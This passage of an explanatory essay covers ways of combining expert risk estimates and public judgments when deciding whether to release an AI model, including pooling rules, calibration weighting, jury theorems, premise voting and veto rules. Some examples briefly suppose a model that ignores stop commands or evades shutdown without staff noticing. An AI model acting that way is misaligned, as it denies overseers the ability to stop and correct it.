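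*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also describes logical defects in both rules. The linear pool's result depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if the model will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. If the experts each update their estimates and the government then averages them, it gets 11.2%. If it averages first and then updates the average, it gets 13.4%. The logarithmic pool gives 2.6% either way.

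But the logarithmic pool's result depends on how the organisers divide up the question. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks and a 0.01% chance from loss of control, and another gives the reverse. If the two kinds of catastrophe can't both happen, each expert puts the total at 1.01%, and pooling the totals gives 1.01%, just over the limit. Pooling each kind separately and adding the results gives only 0.2%. An organiser who wanted the model approved could therefore get it under the limit by asking about each kind separately.

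No formula avoids both problems. Some statisticians reply that a pooled probability is nobody's belief, so it needn't follow the rules for rational beliefs. That is fair in theory, but in practice the order in which an official does the arithmetic could determine whether a government bans a company's product.

Sometimes no average of people's judgments is any good. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Neither sees the other's ball. Someone who draws a white ball will assume that the other person probably drew a black one, so the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. But an observer who hears both people say "probably odd" can work out that both drew white, so the total is two, an even number.

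One safety tester might find that a model sometimes ignores a command to stop, while another finds that the alarm in the data centre is broken. If each assumes that the other safeguard works, both might put the risk at 0.1%. A government that averages their estimates would also get 0.1%, even though the testers know between them that both safeguards are faulty. Experts should therefore share their evidence before anyone combines their estimates.

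### Giving better judges more weight

Equal weights treat a careful expert and a careless one alike. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, which sets the weights by testing the experts. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains how it works. The analyst first asks the experts a set of "seed" questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance each of being below the low value or above the high value, and a 45% chance of falling in each of the two intervals between.

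Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the range, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert with 1, 8, 10 and 1 true answers in the four intervals scores about 0.97. An overconfident expert with five in each interval scores about 0.00014.

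The analyst multiplies this score by another for how informative the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The products become the weights in a linear pool, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. If the two experts above were equally informative and both met the cut-off, the better-calibrated one would get about 7,000 times the weight of the other.

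None of this works without questions with known answers (seed questions), because the analyst has to see which interval each true value falls into. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) had good seed questions because the researchers tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones. But nobody can test the four AI experts on past AI catastrophes of the kind they are forecasting.

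The government could instead ask them to predict AI progress over the next year. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends asking questions about the future rather than the past. But the 2022 tournament showed that accuracy on near-term questions is little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust.

Calleo found another problem, which arises when the seed questions are related. If language models suddenly improve, the true answers to a dozen questions about AI benchmarks may all come out higher than expected, making a good expert look badly calibrated because of a single surprise. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected as many as 68%. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only about as much information as 11 to 13 independent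 ones, although the exact figures depend on how one models the links between questions. Adding more questions helps only up to a point. If every pair of answers has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions provide no more information than about 15 independent ones.

Combining forecasts can improve accuracy even without a good way to weight them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of the tournament participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The government therefore has good reason to ask several experts, even though it does not yet have a good way to tell which of the four to trust most.

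### Why a large panel may be no wiser

The classic argument for asking many people rather than a few is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

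The independence condition rarely holds. Suppose the members of a panel vote on whether the model's risk exceeds 1%, and all of them have read the same news story, which has an 80% chance of being accurate. If the story is accurate, each member has a 70% chance of voting correctly. If it is misleading, each has a 20% chance. Overall, each member is right 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). The table compares them with people who are also right 60% of the time but whose errors are independent.

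| Number of voters | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, shared story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

When voters share a story, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, because adding voters only makes the majority more likely to follow the story. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) puts it, "the group cannot beat the facts". Secret ballots don't solve this, because people who can't copy one another's votes may still have read the same thing.

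A deliberative panel has this problem by design, because everyone gets the same briefing. Withholding the briefing is no solution, because it would make the members less competent as well as more independent. Experts can have the same problem. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels, like juries, rely on a single shared body of evidence. If the government added a fifth expert who repeated a colleague's 5% estimate, the linear pool would rise from 1.5% to 2.2%, although nobody had learned anything new.

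Extra people are more useful if they are given different sources. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's result that a majority can become more accurate when groups tend to make opposite errors, even if some voters are poorly informed. The government could convene two smaller panels, give them briefings by different authors, and treat a disagreement between the panels as a sign that the briefings were driving the votes.

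Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether the risk exceeds 1% has one, but philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct answer to how much risk people should bear. A large vote for the 1% limit is therefore better evidence of what the public wants than of what the limit should be.

### What to report instead of one number

Since no pooling rule is clearly right, the government's advisers should show how the decision changes with the rule. This is a sensitivity analysis, and for the four experts it could look like this:

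| Method | Pooled risk | Decision at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.5% | Block |
| Linear pool without the 0.01% expert | 2.0% | Block |
| Linear pool without the 5% expert | 0.37% | Release |
| Median | 0.55% | Release |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.27% | Release |
| Logarithmic pool without the 0.01% expert | 0.80% | Release |

The table shows that the case for blocking the model depends on a single expert. The median doesn't reflect how extreme that expert's estimate is. If the other three share the remaining weight equally, the linear pool goes over 1% once the 5% expert has about 14% of the weight. So the government only needs to know whether that expert deserves more than that share.

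The advisers can also work out which limits make the choice of pooling rule irrelevant. The linear and logarithmic pools would both allow the release with any limit above 1.5% and both block it with any limit below 0.27%. The panel could say whether it feels strongly that the limit should be 1% rather than 2%. If it doesn't, the choice of rule matters little, since both would allow the release at 2%.

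Changing the proposal is sometimes easier than settling the argument. If all four experts agreed that a safeguard would cut the risk by 35%, the linear pool would fall to 0.99%, and every row of the table except one would allow the release. The linear pool without the 0.01% expert would still be 1.3%, and even halving the risk would leave it just over 1%.

### Voting on reasons or on the result

Instead of averaging, a government could ask a panel to vote on the whole question. Suppose three panellists consider whether the risk exceeds 1% and whether a risk above 1% is unacceptable. Anyone who accepts both claims should support a ban.

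| | The risk exceeds 1% | A risk above 1% is unacceptable | Ban the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a panel can accept both reasons for a ban but reject the ban itself, even when each panellist is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges.

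A group's majority views can even support a plan that every member opposes. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. One majority thinks the danger is serious, another thinks the guard would work, and a third thinks the loss of pay would be bearable. But no employee believes all three things, so all of them oppose the plan.

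List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered every method that

- works for any combination of consistent individual views,
- gives every member the same influence, and
- treats every claim alike, so that the group's view of a claim depends only on how members judge that claim.

No such method can guarantee that the group will take a position on every claim, avoid contradicting itself, and accept whatever follows from its other judgments. A group has to give up one of the conditions or put up with an occasional contradiction.

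Discussion can make the panel's majority votes consistent. With an odd number of members, the votes will be consistent if the members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every claim, all the supporters are at one end and all the opponents at the other. The majority view on each claim is then the view of the person in the middle. But deliberation doesn't reliably produce this arrangement, and a government can't require the panel to keep deliberating until it does.

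The practical alternative is to let some votes determine the others. In a premise vote, the panel votes on the two reasons and accepts the conclusion that follows from them, so the panel bans the model. In a conclusion vote, it votes only on the ban, which fails, so the company may release the model.

Premise voting can be much more accurate than conclusion voting when the reasons are factual. Suppose a ban is right only if the model can evade shutdown and staff wouldn't notice, and both claims are true. Each of 25 panellists has a 70% chance of judging each claim correctly, independently of the other claim and the other panellists. A premise vote then supports the ban about 97% of the time. In a conclusion vote, each person supports the ban only if they judge both claims correctly, which happens 49% of the time, so the majority supports it only about 46% of the time. If just one claim is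 true, premise voting wrongly supports a ban slightly more often than conclusion voting, but still less than 2% of the time.

Premise voting also gives the government reasons it can publish and others can check. But people can misstate their views to get the result they want. B and C both oppose the ban, and either could prevent it by voting against a claim they believe. In a conclusion vote, neither would gain by lying.

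The usual approach is a premise vote in which experts settle the first column and the public settles the second. This avoids the contradiction, but it can produce a ban that most of the experts and most of the public oppose. The government should at least take both votes. If the results differ, it can show the panel the table before acting and ask whether anyone wants to reconsider.

### The impossibility of combining beliefs and values separately

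The division of labour has a deeper mathematical problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered a group that combines its members' probabilities in one step and their values in another, then chooses the option with the best expected result. They asked for three things:

- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values.
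- If the members all agree on the probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option if there is another that every member prefers. (Economists call this the Pareto condition.)

They proved that only a dictatorial method of combining beliefs meets these conditions, meaning the group always adopts one member's probabilities and ignores everyone else's.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result in a different way. He imagined an observer who ranks options for a group. The observer must be as rational as the group's members and must respect their unanimous preferences (the Pareto condition). If the members' probabilities and values differ enough, the observer has to copy one member's probabilities or one member's values. A stricter version of the Pareto condition, which also applies when some members are indifferent, can be met only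 if the members share the same probabilities or the same values.

A duel shows where the trouble comes from. In an example by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, two gentlemen agree to fight to the death, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. Each also believes that he has an 85% chance of winning, so to each of them the duel is worth

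0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10.

Both therefore prefer the duel to no duel. But their chances of winning can't both be 85%, and an observer who averages their beliefs gives each a 50% chance. Whoever wins, the average of their values is (1 − 5) ÷ 2 = −2, so the observer prefers no duel. Averaging beliefs and values has led the observer to reject a duel that both participants want.

Gilboa and colleagues think the observer has done nothing wrong. The two men agree only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite interests. Mongin had called this "spurious unanimity" and argued that it gives society no reason to follow the shared preference. He described a poor country whose people all want a bridge to its rich neighbour. Half of them want the old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it, while the other half love the old way of life and expect the bridge to leave it unchanged.

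Residents could also approve the housing model unanimously for opposite reasons, half because they expect it to replace the office's staff and half because they expect it not to. A council that counted only the votes would miss that half of the residents were about to get something they didn't want. It would have to ask for their reasons to find out. Experts' recommendations can hide disagreement too. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin describes an insurer who can't get probabilities from a panel of experts and asks them only which policies they prefer. The insurer then can't tell whether the experts agree about the risks.

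The impossibility disappears if spurious unanimity doesn't count. Gilboa and colleagues applied the Pareto condition only to choices in which everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They proved that society's values must then be a weighted sum of its members' values, and that its probabilities must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities (the linear pool). This largely restores the division of labour, because a government can combine beliefs and values separately if it is willing to overrule some unanimous preferences.

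A government may have to overrule a unanimous public even when people agree for the same reasons. Suppose every member of the public thinks the AI model's risk is 0.1% and would accept up to 1%, while every expert puts it at 2%. The public unanimously wants the release, but a government that combines the experts' estimate with the public's limit will block it. That seems right if the experts have good evidence, but officials shouldn't then claim to be doing what the public asked for, because they are doing what they think it would ask for if it believed the experts.

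In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) object that agreement about probabilities can also mislead. People may give the same figure only because each lacks something the others know, as the two safety testers did when they both said 0.1%. Pivato and Tchouante also see no reason why one theorem should settle both what a group ought to believe, which is a question about evidence, and what it ought to value, which is a question about ethics, and they prove separate results for the two. Their result about beliefs allows the group to keep a range of probabilities instead of choosing one, provided the range stays within that of its members' own beliefs.

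### Rules that defer to neither side

A government could compare such a range with a limit set by the public. It would let the company release the model if the whole range were below the limit, and block the release if the whole range were above it. If the experts reported 0.01% to 5% and the public set the limit at 1%, the range would include the limit, so the public would also have to say in advance what should happen when the experts can't tell whether the risk is above or below it.

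One way to ask is how much weight the worst estimate should get, an approach that goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. If the government gives the highest estimate a weight of *q* and the lowest the rest, it blocks the release when

*q* × 5% + (1 − *q*) × 0.01% > 1%,

which happens once *q* is above about 0.2. Pivato and Tchouante treat this attitude to uncertainty as a third question, one of prudence, separate from both belief and value. The experts have no special authority over it, so it is reasonable to put it to the public, though the panel would need a concrete example to make sense of *q*.

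The drawback is that whoever chooses the experts also determines the ends of the range. One extra expert who says 20% would make the range four times as wide. In *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, Hahn, Madsen and Reed (2022) propose a way to handle expert disagreement in general. Researchers would map the arguments and evidence on each side, and leading proponents would check the map. A large sample of people in the field would then rate how convincing they found each position. Policymakers would receive both the map and the poll, and could see whether 5% was a common view or one person's. Hahn and colleagues had only tested the mapping on a small scale, and someone would still have to decide who counts as being in the field for the poll.

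Another rule gives each group a veto, so the company can release the model only if neither the experts nor the public panel objects. This makes dangerous approvals rarer and unnecessary bans more common. Suppose each group would object to 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, independently of the other. If either group can veto a release, only 4% of dangerous models get through, but 36% of harmless ones are blocked. If both groups must object to stop a release, 36% of dangerous models get through and 4% of harmless ones are blocked. If the panel believes whatever the experts tell it, the two always object together, so the panel's veto has no effect.

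A veto also leaves open how each group decides. Only one of the four experts thinks the risk is above 1%, so the experts would not object by majority vote, but they would block the release if a single objection were enough. Vetoes also favour the status quo, which is sensible when the alternative to a new model is to go without it, but not when the alternative is an older model with a known flaw.

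The most flexible rule lets officials decide, but requires them to publish their reasons whenever they depart from the experts' range or the public's limit. An official who allowed the release would have to explain why the 5% estimate was wrong or why the limit shouldn't apply. List and Pettit describe a similar way out of the discursive dilemma, in which a group can let one person resolve its contradictions as long as members who think that person has misused the power can appeal to an independent body.

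In November 2020, none of the 11 outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted to accept the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as evidence that it worked. The agency approved the drug the following June, explaining that it cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. Publishing this reasoning didn't persuade the critics, but it gave them a specific claim to dispute. The agency also required the company to test that claim in another trial.

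Officials can always write their reasons after making up their minds, so the duty to give reasons is worth little unless those reasons are specific enough to turn out wrong. If an official discounts the 5% estimate because tests found that the model always obeys commands to stop, the official should state this in the approval, which should lapse if the model disobeys such a command in a later test.
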